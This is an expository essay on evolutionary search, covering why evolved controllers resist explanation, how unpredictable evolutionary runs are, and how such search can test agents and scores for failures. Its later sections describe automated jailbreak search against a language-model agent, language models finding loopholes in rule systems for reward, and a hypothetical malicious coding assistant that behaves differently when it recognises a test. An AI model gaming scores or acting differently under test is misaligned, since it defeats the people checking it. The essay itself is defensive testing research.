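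Do and colleagues measured organisation by changing each weight slightly and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass this check. A weight with almost no effect would also pass, so a high score shows that a network is robust, but not necessarily that anyone can explain what its weights do.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether good organisation has practical benefits by repeatedly training networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back. The well-organised networks damaged the rest of the picture much less, as long as the change suited their existing organisation. Both researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so this result does not independently confirm it.

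### What makes a controller opaque

What a controller runs on limits how completely researchers can explain it. In Avida, they could trace the step-counting organism's program instruction by instruction, because nothing outside the simulated computer could affect it. On Thompson's chip, the silicon, the temperature and the wiring beside a signal could all affect the circuit, and he had no complete list of what else might. Simulation avoids this problem by leaving out such physical effects, but they were what made his circuit so compact. Bird and Layzell describe the same trade-off, in which restricting the search makes circuits easier to understand but rules out unconventional designs such as the radio.

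The encoding affects how much of a solution a person can understand. Wilson's programs used functions with known meanings, whereas Thompson's genome specified individual connections and did not favour separate modules. But a helpful encoding does not guarantee a readable solution. The gradient-trained skull network was disorganised even though it contained the same types of neuron as the evolved one, including some that make symmetry easy to express.

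Selection pressure explains much of the remaining difficulty. Picbreeder's algorithm produced tidy networks when people chose pictures that interested them, but bloated ones when the goal was to match a target. The retina networks became more modular when connections were penalised. These results suggest that evolution doesn't always produce tangled networks.

The number of parts in a controller is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Thompson and Layzell could not identify the timer in a circuit of 32 cells, and Beer needed a long paper to explain a controller with 14 neurons. The Picbreeder skull network, in its layered form, has 24 distinct patterns of neuron activity, and Kumar and colleagues showed all of them in a single figure.

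## Why the outcome of an evolutionary run is hard to predict

Thompson and Layzell had a finished circuit to study when they tried to explain it, but someone trying to predict a run has nothing to examine yet. People who call evolutionary search unpredictable may mean that nobody can tell which behaviour a run will find, that nobody can tell how an evolved agent will act in conditions it has never met, or that knowing the algorithm helps with neither. The evidence for these three claims differs, and people often overstate the third.

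### Two hundred runs from one ancestor

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) started 200 populations in Avida from the same ancestor, a program that could only copy itself. Organisms earned points for following a path. Each organism got one random number as its cue for a left turn and another for a right turn, so it could not inherit the meaning of either, and the best strategy was to learn them. Every path had a left turn before any right turn, so an organism could store the first turning cue it met as "left" and work out "right" by elimination.

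After about 3,600 generations, this kind of learning had evolved in only 16 populations. In 140 others, the organisms turned the same way by default and corrected themselves when that was wrong. Another 24 hardly followed the path, and the remaining 20 used hedged or mixed strategies.

The ancestor, the fitness function and the mutation rates were the same in every run, so the differences came from chance, including which mutations happened and in what order. Order matters because a type that takes over the population raises the score that later mutations have to beat. If two rival improvements arise with probabilities u₁ and u₂ per birth, the chance that the first appears before the second is u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Among the light-seeking robots' genomes, loopers outnumber textbook steerers by about seven to one, so random draws would produce a looper first about seven times out of eight, but this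 ratio isn't enough to predict the outcome of a particular run.

Ferguson and Ofria also measured how the odds of evolving learning changed during a run. They took four populations that had evolved learning, revived ancestors from along each line of descent, and evolved about 50 new populations from each ancestor. The share of these replays that evolved learning shows how likely learning was from that point on. In one line, the share was 8% at the start and 92% after the 484th change to the genome, although learning did not appear until the 537th. The 484th change made one instruction redundant and had no effect on the score. A later mutation could replace the spare instruction with a useful right turn.

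In each of the four lines, the most important step raised the chance of learning by 36 to 64 percentage points. Two of these steps had no effect on the score when they arose, one raised it and one lowered it. Before the harmful mutation, organisms told left from right by checking which cue was the smaller number, which works half the time. The mutation replaced this with a check for whether two numbers were equal, and at first the organisms lost what learning they had. Six steps later, another mutation combined with it to raise the score dramatically, and reliable learning followed.

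The chance of learning could also fall. In the line that later reached 92%, it passed 50% at step 432 and then dropped back to 20%. The organisms had been storing the left cue without using it, so mutations could break the code that stored it without lowering the score.

These percentages are rough, because with 50 replays an estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Picking the largest of many noisy jumps also exaggerates its size, and the four lines were unusual because all of them had succeeded. But in the line that reached 92%, the chance of learning stayed about that high in every later replay, so that jump was not just noise. The jump was not visible in the score.

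Small changes to the fitness function can also have large effects. For example, doubling a small penalty can determine whether walkers that swing their heads take over the population or die out.

### Separating chance, history and adaptation

Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to measure these influences in a 1995 experiment on bacteria. They evolved several populations in one environment, took organisms from each, and used each organism to found new populations in a second environment. In an invented example, founder A scores 10 in the new environment and founder B scores 14. Three populations descended from A finish at 30, 34 and 38, and three from B at 40, 44 and 48. The overall average rises from 12 to 39, and this 27-point gain is due to adaptation. Populations with the same founder differ from their group's average by about 4 points, which is due to chance. The two groups'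 averages differ by 10 points, which is mostly due to history.

*Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (Wagenaar and Adami, 2004) reports a similar experiment with digital organisms. Adaptation mattered most, and history less, when the second environment was unlike the first. When the two were similar, populations adapted more slowly and history mattered more. Populations that had evolved few computing abilities in the first environment could not acquire them in the second.

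Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, varied how much evolutionary history the founding organisms had. They evolved ten populations in Avida for about 66,000 generations, with rewards for 38 logic functions. They took the most common organism from each population at an early, a middle and a late point, and used each one to found ten populations in each of two new environments, 600 populations in all. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

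| New environment | Founders taken early | Founders taken late |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new functions rewarded | adaptation several times as large as history | history at least as large as adaptation |
| Only new functions rewarded | adaptation larger than history | adaptation still larger than history |

In environments that still rewarded the old functions, founders kept their head start, and those with a long history had less left to gain. Founders' scores fell sharply as soon as they entered environments that rewarded only new functions, because they could perform almost none of them.

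Bundy and colleagues also tracked genome length, which had little effect on the score. In both environments, genome length depended almost entirely on chance and history. One can therefore predict with some confidence that scores will rise, but not how traits with little or no effect on the score will evolve. The experiment did not classify behaviour, but the same reasoning should apply to details such as whether a lamp-seeking robot drives backwards, and many surprises involve such details.

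### What computability rules out

An evolutionary run is a computer program, and no general method exists for answering some questions about programs. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no single method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies it to its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The method would be wrong about this program, so it can't exist. Henry Rice later extended the result to any question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

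Lehman and colleagues cite this result for their claim that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. That claim is looser than the theorem, which proves only that no single method can predict the outcome of every program. A method could still work for a particular program or a restricted kind of program. The controllers of Watson and colleagues' robots, for example, are simple enough to work out by hand.

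Turing's theorem also concerns programs that might run forever. A simulated evolutionary run with a fixed number of generations always stops, and anyone who has the code and the random seed (the number that fixes all its random choices) can find the result by running a copy. Researchers would like a shortcut that takes less work than the run itself, but the theorem doesn't establish whether one exists for a given controller.

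There is a partial shortcut for programs that play Core War, a game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Warriors can overwrite each other's instructions and their own, and a small change to the code can completely change the result of a battle. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors with MAP-Elites, using GPT-4.1 mini to write and edit the code. They measured a warrior's general ability as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied in battles of up to 80,000 steps.

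They then tried to predict this figure from the code alone. A neural network turned each warrior's code into a list of numbers, and a simple linear formula estimated the warrior's ability from the list. The formula accounted for 46% of the variation in ability among warriors they had not used to fit it. That is too little to predict a single warrior's ability reliably, and the formula might do worse on other code because the test warriors came from the same searches. Still, the code alone allows some prediction, which one might not have expected in this game.

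### Agents in conditions they never met

Selection can act only on what happens during the run. Suppose a controller can receive 30 different sensor readings and chooses one of two actions for each, but only 10 of the readings ever occur while the search is scoring it. For any set of choices on those 10, 2²⁰ controllers (more than a million) make the same choices and get the same score. They differ only in what they do with the other 20 readings.

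Most controllers, such as neural networks, differ from lookup tables because the parameters that produce good behaviour in familiar conditions also affect behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions therefore isn't random. It may even be good, but selection does nothing to make it good or keep it good. Wagenaar and Adami found that populations quickly lost the ability to perform computations that their new environment no longer rewarded.

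The Core War study measured how well evolved programs perform under new conditions. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 rounds of editing per search. Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. The searches still produced some general skill, since a warrior the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7%.

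Evolving against more opponents made the warriors less specialised. In the main experiment, each round evolved a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, and later champions did better against human-written warriors that weren't used in their evolution. One warrior beat or tied almost 85% of them. Widening the conditions of selection creates selection pressure for more general behaviour, although the score still can't measure how a warrior would do against an opponent unlike any in the set.

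### How far separate runs agree

Kumar and colleagues ran the main experiment 96 times, each time from a different human-written warrior. They described a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the 317 human-written opponents, and its code by the list of numbers from the neural network. Over the rounds, the champions of different runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and detectable only in statistics across many runs. According to the fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

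A list of scores describes behaviour only coarsely, because two warriors that win by different tactics can have the same list. Some of the convergence may be simply because the champions were all getting stronger.

When a language model writes the mutations, separate runs can also reach similar results because the model tends to produce similar programs. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had models edit a program up to 300 times in a row without any selection, and most chains of edits kept returning to a small number of programs. This happened across seven model configurations, though how much depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Similar results from two such runs are therefore weak evidence that the task has one natural solution. In Core War, the variety of the code is evidence against this explanation, but every run used the same model, so repeating the experiment with another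 model would be a better test.

Other searches with language models differ in how consistent their runs are. In *ReVEL* (2026), ten runs took different paths to solutions of similar quality. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), ten runs with identical settings ended with very different scores, and some stopped improving early. That search kept only its best program and accepted only edits that improved it, so a run could get stuck on a program the model failed to improve. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that such variation makes it expensive to check whether an apparent improvement is reliable.

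Runs can also reach the same result by different routes. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, found that complex functions in digital organisms built on simpler ones that had evolved earlier, but no particular intermediate stage was essential. This is compatible with the large jumps that Ferguson and Ofria measured, because a mutation can make a result much more likely without being necessary for it.

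The same kinds of loophole also recur across experiments. Sims's walkers and Krcah's jumpers both evolved to be tall, creatures in several simulators gained speed from physics errors, and programs in different experiments scored well by skipping most of the work. A designer who knows these cases can expect similar failures but can't predict each instance, such as a creature that gets airborne by knocking two of its own corners together. AlphaEvolve's users kept running into new hacks even with a critique agent that covered the common ones.

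Lo and Zhao can predict exactly where a misdirected search will end up because the evaluator's target in their model is a number they choose. In a real experiment, nobody has written that target down. Researchers can safely predict that a fitness function will have some loophole, but to repair the experiment they need to predict which part will fail.

### Surprises that look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas, along with several possible outcomes. He told some of them which outcome had occurred. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

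A reader of the anecdotes about evolution is in the same position. "Tall creatures fall further" sounds obvious to someone who has just read that the creatures evolved to be tall and fall over. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this, and argue that the experimenters are well placed to report whether they were surprised. That is reasonable, but the experimenters also knew the result by the time they told the story. Some may have forgotten a colleague's warning, and others may have come to feel that they had half expected the result.

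Writing down predictions with probabilities before the run would avoid this problem. For Ferguson and Ofria's experiment, an ideal forecaster would have given each run an 8% chance of evolving learning and a 70% chance of evolving error correction. Her forecasts would have matched the overall results of the 200 runs, but she could not have said which 16 would evolve learning.

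## Using evolutionary search as a safety test

Even if developers can't predict which run will produce a dangerous behaviour, they can use evolutionary search to look for it before anyone relies on the agent. They can keep a finished agent fixed and evolve test scenarios that make it fail, or they can evolve disposable agents against a proposed score to find out what the score actually rewards.

### Evolving scenarios that make an agent fail

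When the agent is fixed, each genome describes a test scenario. For a self-driving car, it might list the weather, the positions of other vehicles and the moment when a pedestrian steps out. The search then works as follows:

1. Generate a population of random scenarios.
2. Run the same agent in each one.
3. Score each scenario by how close the agent came to failing.
4. Save any failures.
5. Replace the scenarios that the agent handled easily with altered copies of those that troubled it, and return to step 2.

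The score should measure how close the agent comes to failing, because outright failures may be too rare to get the search started (the bootstrap problem again). Even if no member of the first population produces a crash, some will come closer than others, and selection can favour those.

In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop once it brakes, and travels another 10 metres for every second it takes to detect a pedestrian. The genome sets how far ahead the pedestrian appears and how hard it is raining, and the rain affects the detection time. The search favours scenarios that leave the car the least room to spare.

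| Scenario | Pedestrian appears | Rain | Detection time | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m ahead | light | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| B | 22 m ahead | none | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| C, child of B | 22 m ahead | heavy | 1.0 s | 2 m |
| D, child of C | 19 m ahead | heavy | 1.0 s | −1 m |
| E, child of C | 8 m ahead | heavy | 1.0 s | −12 m |

The car hits the pedestrian in both D and E. Scenario D reveals a fault, slow detection in heavy rain, because a car that detected the pedestrian in half a second would have stopped with 4 metres to spare. In Scenario E, no car could have stopped in 8 metres at that speed, so the crash isn't evidence of a fault. But E has the most extreme score, so selection favours it, and the population will soon fill with scenarios in which pedestrians step out right in front of the car. The fitness function of a scenario search can have loopholes too. Here the developer could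 discard any scenario in which an ideal driver, who brakes instantly, would also crash.

### From vehicle faults to language-model agents

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory were testing controllers this way in the early 1990s. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) subjected the controller of an autonomous vehicle to simulated faults. They used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search that relies heavily on recombination, to search for the smallest set of faults that degraded the vehicle's performance and the largest set that it could tolerate.

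Small sets of faults matter most because they are the most likely to occur. If each fault has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring on a trip, a given pair will occur once in a million trips and a given set of three once in a billion. A search that only maximised damage would tend to switch on every fault at once, and the engineers would learn little from that.

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a similar search on neural networks that name the main object in a picture. They ran MAP-Elites with one cell for each of the 1,000 categories a network could recognise, and used the network's confidence as the score. Many of the winning images looked to people like abstract patterns or static, yet the network labelled some of them as a starfish or an electric guitar with over 99% confidence. Lehman points out that a single evolutionary run produced many different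 failures, and suggests evolving scenarios for robot controllers in the same way. He cites a 2010 experiment in which Goldsby and Cheng used novelty search to probe a robot's navigation system and the software that controls a car's door locks.

An agent's failure can depend on a long sequence of events, which makes it harder to encode than a picture. STARLA, which Amirhossein Zolfagharian and colleagues published in 2023, tests agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its genomes are whole episodes, meaning sequences of states and actions. To recombine two episodes, it finds a point in each where the agent was in a similar situation, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. A separate statistical model, trained on earlier episodes, estimates how likely the new episode is to contain a fault. STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing on two simple tasks, balancing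 a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. But the agent might never go through a spliced episode, so a tester has to replay it with the real agent before counting it as a failure.

Some failures also depend on what a person does. In 2021, Matthew Fontaine and Stefanos Nikolaidis tested software that shares control of a robot arm with a human operator. The software estimates which object the operator is steering towards and helps the arm get there. They used MAP-Elites to collect failures across many combinations of object positions and operator movements. This variety helps with diagnosis because a failure points to the software if the operator was nearly perfect, but may be nobody's fault if the operator was erratic. MAP-Elites explored the scenarios better than random simulation or a search for the single worst case. Some of the failures confirmed earlier theory about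 the two control methods tested, and others were unexpected.

*AV-FUZZER* (2020) applies scenario search to Baidu Apollo, an industrial system for cars that drive without human supervision under set conditions. The genetic algorithm alters the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles to reduce the car's safety margin, which is roughly the room it has ahead minus the distance it needs to stop. The algorithm also restarts from very different traffic situations so that it doesn't keep finding the same crash. AV-FUZZER found five distinct types of safety violation, while the other testing methods in the comparison found at most two. Counting types is more useful than counting crashes, because a search that has found one crash can produce many slight variations of it.

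### Testing an agent with evolved messages

For an agent built on a language model, a scenario can be a message. Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, began with a library of over 128,000 adversarial messages, which try to make an agent break its rules, and 50,000 harmless ones. Their system sends the agent a message and grades the reply from 0 to 100, where a higher grade means a more serious failure. The grade decides what the system does next:

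- Below 50, it tries a message from a different part of the library.
- From 50 to just under 80, it tries similar messages.
- From 80 to just under 100, it rewrites the message using one of a set of known techniques.
- At 100, it treats that weakness as fully explored and moves elsewhere.

The harmless messages prevent an agent from looking safe by refusing everything. An agent that always refused scored 4.5 on adversarial messages, which is very good, but 79.9 on harmless ones. An agent that always tried to comply scored 69.1 on adversarial messages and 7.71 on harmless ones.

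Pai and colleagues ran three ten-step versions of the search against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out which parts of the search mattered.

| Version | Average grade | Grades of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 79.76 | 3 |
| Library only, no rewriting | 42.86 | 1 |
| Rewriting only | 54.79 | 0 |

They conclude that the search works best when it combines exploring the library with rewriting. That is plausible, but each row is a single run of ten messages, so much of the difference could be luck. The averages also measure how consistently a search stayed near failures, while a developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know how many different failures the search found. The version without rewriting had the lowest average but still reached a grade of 100 at its sixth step.

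Gemini 2.5 Flash was the agent under test, and it also graded the replies and rewrote the messages. If it fails to detect some kind of harmful reply, it will give those replies low grades, and the search will move away from the messages that produced them. Three other language models later agreed that the messages with grades of 100 had succeeded, which makes false alarms less likely, but rechecking only the top grades can't reveal failures that the grader missed. Pai and colleagues treat the grades as a way to compare agents, not as a guarantee of safety, and note that the search can't go much beyond what its starting library and rewriting techniques allow.

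### Evolving agents to find faults in a score

A scenario search can reveal errors in the score even when the agent performs well. Coletti, Gao and colleagues (2021) used an evolutionary algorithm called Gremlin, which they had built to find situations in which a self-driving car drove poorly. They replaced the car with a "perfect driver" robot in a virtual town and kept the criteria for judging its driving. If a driver known to be good gets a bad score, the criteria or the simulation must be at fault.

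A developer can also test a score by evolving agents to maximise it. Robert Feldt, whose evolved brake controllers had exposed an overflow in his simulator, proposed in the late 1990s that software teams use evolution to learn about a problem before they commit to a design. The team can discard the evolved candidates afterwards. If the best one scores highly without doing the job, the team has found a fault in its specification while it is still easy to fix. AlphaEvolve's users already do something similar with their short first runs.

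*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) contains the largest direct comparison of search methods for this purpose. It introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated systems of written rules. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted. The last 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

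In each system, a language model reads the rules and the list of what earns points, then writes a strategy without being told to look for loopholes. A second model works out what actions the strategy involves, what they would lead to and how many points they would earn. In one historical system, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket rules. One known loophole is to book a cheaper flight that connects in the destination city and leave the airport there.

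The study compared four methods, each with 60 strategies per system:

- One-pass sampling asks the model for all 60 strategies without giving it any feedback.
- Repeated prompting adds a new rule to the prompt whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, then asks again.
- Evolutionary prompting starts with a population of sampled strategies, has the model combine and alter the high scorers, and keeps the best.
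- Reinforcement learning also adds new rules, but changes the model's weights to make high-scoring strategies more likely.

This table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The last column averages the other three, weighted by the number of systems.

| Method | Historical | Planted | Invented worlds | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
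| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 46.1 |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 56.1 |

The percentages for the historical regulations are consistent with ten known loopholes in each system, or 320 in all. On that reading, evolution found 171, one-pass sampling found 172 and reinforcement learning found 196. Evolution therefore did no better on these regulations than one-pass sampling, which asks the model 60 times. It did better than sampling on the planted loopholes and slightly worse when the same loopholes appeared in invented worlds. Reinforcement learning led only on the historical regulations.

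The evolved strategies were also less realistic. On the historical systems, a language model rated their feasibility at 1.9 out of 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning, though it rated their potential harm as more severe. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* attributes the lower feasibility to invented institutional details. Selection probably contributed, because it keeps whatever scores highest, and a simulator that takes strategies as text may award points for a form or committee that doesn't exist. The evolved strategies would then be exploiting the simulator instead of the regulation.

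The counts depend on another language model, which classified whether each strategy matched a known loophole. It agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. But a broad strategy that mentions many tricks can match many loopholes. One airline strategy from reinforcement learning matched nine of the ten, and according to the study, the model may overcount matches for such strategies.

The choice of language model mattered about as much as the choice of search method. Reinforcement learning with four other models found between 46.3% and 51.9% of the historical loopholes, fewer than one-pass sampling found with the main model.

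These results don't support using evolution by default to look for loopholes when a language model writes the candidates. The model already proposes sensible strategies, and 60 attempts give selection little chance to improve on them. Oved and colleagues similarly found that independent sampling nearly matched evolution on several programming tasks when both used the same number of tokens. Evolution is more useful when a candidate is a list of positions and speeds, as in the driving tests, because random lists are rarely close to a failure and the search can use each near miss to decide where to look next. In either case, a tester should give plain random sampling the same budget and compare the results, because sampling may be enough.

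### What it means when a search finds nothing

Random testing can put an upper limit on how often an agent fails. If an agent fails in a fraction p of the situations it will meet, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent random trials. For small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent that passes 3,000 trials therefore has a failure rate of at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

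A limit of 0.1% may be too high, because it still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million trips. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require the agent to pass three million trials, which is why developers turn to directed search.

Unlike random testing, a directed search that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit on the agent's failure rate, because its trials are neither random nor independent. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of scenarios, but all of these lie in a region with no near misses around it. With 3,000 random trials, a tester would almost certainly find a failure. An evolutionary search might instead start with 100 random scenarios, with a 37% chance that all of them miss the region, and spend its other 2,900 trials on variations of the scenarios where the agent came closest to failing. Those scenarios may be nowhere near the region. Evolutionary search is good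 at finding failures when near misses lead to them, but it can do worse than random testing when they don't.

Planting faults and counting how many a search finds helps people interpret a search that finds nothing. If a search finds only half of the planted faults, it will probably miss many accidental ones too. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a rule contains a certain loophole, and runs a search that finds 53.4% of such loopholes, as evolution did on SocioHack's historical systems. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a loophole falls only to about 32%. This calculation assumes the loophole is as easy to find as the known ones, which may be unusually easy because people had already found them.

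Even the limit from random trials assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* with a coding assistant that the developer initially believes has a 50% chance of being malicious. If a malicious assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time, and this one passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is malicious fall below 1 in 20,000. This calculation doesn't hold if a malicious assistant would behave differently during tests.

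That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of 1%. If a malicious assistant writes insecure code only 0.1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and the probability that this assistant is malicious only falls to 27%. At a rate of 0.01%, the probability is still 47.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the tests. Kovařík and colleagues plan for 10,000 uses after the tests, during which a malicious assistant would write insecure code about ten times at the 0.1% rate and about once at the 0.01% rate.

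The larger problem is that a system may behave differently when it can recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. They also cite Ofria's digital organisms, which evolved to behave differently during tests even though they couldn't reason. If an agent can tell tests from real use, passing more tests of the same kind doesn't lower its estimated failure rate in use. The tester has to make tests harder to distinguish from real use or monitor the agent while people are using it.

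### How often the failures would happen

The number of failures a search finds doesn't show how common failures are in ordinary use. A search might find 50 crashes for a car that would crash once in a thousand trips and 50 for another that would crash once in a billion, because selection favours failures however rare they are. The 50 crashes may also all be copies of the same crash.

To estimate an overall failure rate, a tester needs to know how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a search shows that fog is dangerous, and the car then crashes in 10 of 100 random trials in fog. If fog occurs on 1 trip in 1,000, it adds about one crash per 10,000 trips. The tester also runs 100 random trials in clear weather, with no crashes. By the 3/n rule, the crash rate in clear weather could still be as high as about 3%, which is hundreds of times the estimated contribution of fog. The search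 helped her decide where to run extra trials, but most of her remaining uncertainty is about the ordinary conditions it avoided.

The search can find failures only in scenarios it can generate. If the scenario genome can't represent cyclists, the search won't reveal that the car fails to detect them. In quality-diversity search, the descriptor adds a second limit. A crash caused by glare and one caused by a faulty sensor may fall in the same cell, and the search will then discard one of them. Changing the descriptor between runs takes little effort and can uncover failures that the previous descriptor grouped together.

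### False alarms and narrow repairs

Some failures come from errors in the simulator. If it makes the road too slippery, a search will soon find corners where every car skids, just as Sims's creatures found errors in simulated water. A developer who trusts these results may make a good controller worse, for example by slowing it down on corners it handles safely in reality. One way to notice this problem is to run another driver in the same scenario, as Coletti and colleagues did with their perfect driver. If every driver fails, the scenario may be impossible or the simulator may be wrong.

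Simulator errors that hide failures are harder to notice than errors that create false ones. If the simulated road has too much grip, for example, the car won't skid on corners where a real one would, and the search moves away from those corners because it finds no failures there. Lehman lists this among the ways evolved controllers could cause accidents, since a simulation may leave out the rare situations that matter for safety. Replaying the failures on a real vehicle won't reveal such an error, so the tester also has to try some scenarios there that the agent passed in simulation.

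Repairing a confirmed failure may fix only the examples that the search found, so researchers need to search again to learn how well the repair worked. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added their fooling images to the training data under a new label for fakes, retrained the network and ran the search again. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the search still found meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence, even after 15 rounds of retraining. For a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object, a single round reduced the typical confidence of the new images from 88% to about 12%.

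SocioHack's designers ran such a cycle for longer in five of the historical systems, continuing reinforcement learning for 100 rounds instead of 10. A language model wrote a new rule each time a strategy succeeded. For the US government purchasing rules, the run produced 46 distinct loopholes and 42 new rules. The best scores usually came early, but new loopholes kept appearing until the end. Many later strategies reused earlier tricks in forms that complied with the wording of the new rules.

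Making the penalties for bad outcomes up to 20 times as large did not solve the problem either. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them. A larger penalty helps only against strategies that trigger it, and most loopholes work by avoiding the penalty.

These repairs failed for much the same reason as the first repair to Krcah's jumping creatures, which ruled out towers but still rewarded being tall. A rule against one strategy doesn't remove what made that strategy successful, so similar strategies can still work. In the airline example, a rule against leaving at a connecting city doesn't change the prices that make the longer ticket cheaper. But sometimes a narrow rule is a developer's only practical option, since changing the prices would affect everyone who buys a ticket.

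### A procedure for testing a score

Suppose, for example, that a developer plans to reward an office-cleaning robot for the amount of dirt it picks up. Lehman suggests that the robot might knock over a plant to get at the soil. The developer can look for problems like this before relying on the score.

1. **Choose a hidden measure.** The developer needs a second measure of success that the search never sees. Lehman mentions testing by hand how dirty the carpet is before and after the robot has worked. This is too slow to use for every candidate, but she can use it on a few dozen. It should not share sensors or code with the score, because a fault that affects both would go unnoticed.

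2. **Plant some known faults.** In a copy of the simulator, she adds a few loopholes of her own, such as a bin that refills itself. If the search misses most of them, she should improve it before drawing any conclusions from what it finds elsewhere.

3. **Run several independent searches.** One run may settle on a single trick and never find another. In Ferguson and Ofria's experiment, learning evolved in only 8% of runs. If a loophole is as hard to reach as that, ten runs have a 57% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 36 runs. She should use different random seeds and starting populations, use more than one descriptor if she searches for variety, and give random sampling the same budget for comparison.

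4. **Inspect the top scorers.** She applies the hidden measure to the best few candidates from each run and to some chosen at random. A robot that collects a lot of dirt but leaves the carpet no cleaner has found a loophole. She should also watch the robots at work, because a carpet test won't reveal that they are breaking vases. A language model can help to sort the candidates but shouldn't have the final word. When SocioHack's designers asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative.

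5. **Replay the results outside the simulator.** She runs the suspicious candidates on a real robot in an empty room, or at least in a second simulator with different physics code. If the trick disappears, she needs to repair the simulator and not the score. She also replays some candidates that looked harmless, in case the simulator is hiding real damage.

6. **Repair the cause.** Subtracting points for knocked-over plants would leave the robot free to empty a bin instead. Rewarding it for how clean the floor is at the end, as long as no new dirt has come from plants or bins, deals with both. Before making the change, she sets aside some of the tricks that the search found and designs the repair using only the others. If the tricks she set aside still work afterwards, the repair is too narrow.

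7. **Search again from the beginning.** A population that evolved under the old score will be full of candidates that specialise in the old loophole, so she starts with new ones. She keeps the earlier exploits as a permanent test, because a later change may let them back in. She repeats steps 3 to 6 until several new searches in a row find nothing and the hidden measure rises along with the score.

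8. **Measure the failure rate of the finished robot.** After training the robot that she intends to use, she first evolves scenarios against it and repairs what they reveal. She then runs fresh random trials that resemble the offices where it will work. If it gets through 3,000 trials without damaging anything, the limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. If it fails once, the limit rises to about 0.16%. If she then changes the robot to fix that failure, she has to start the count again.
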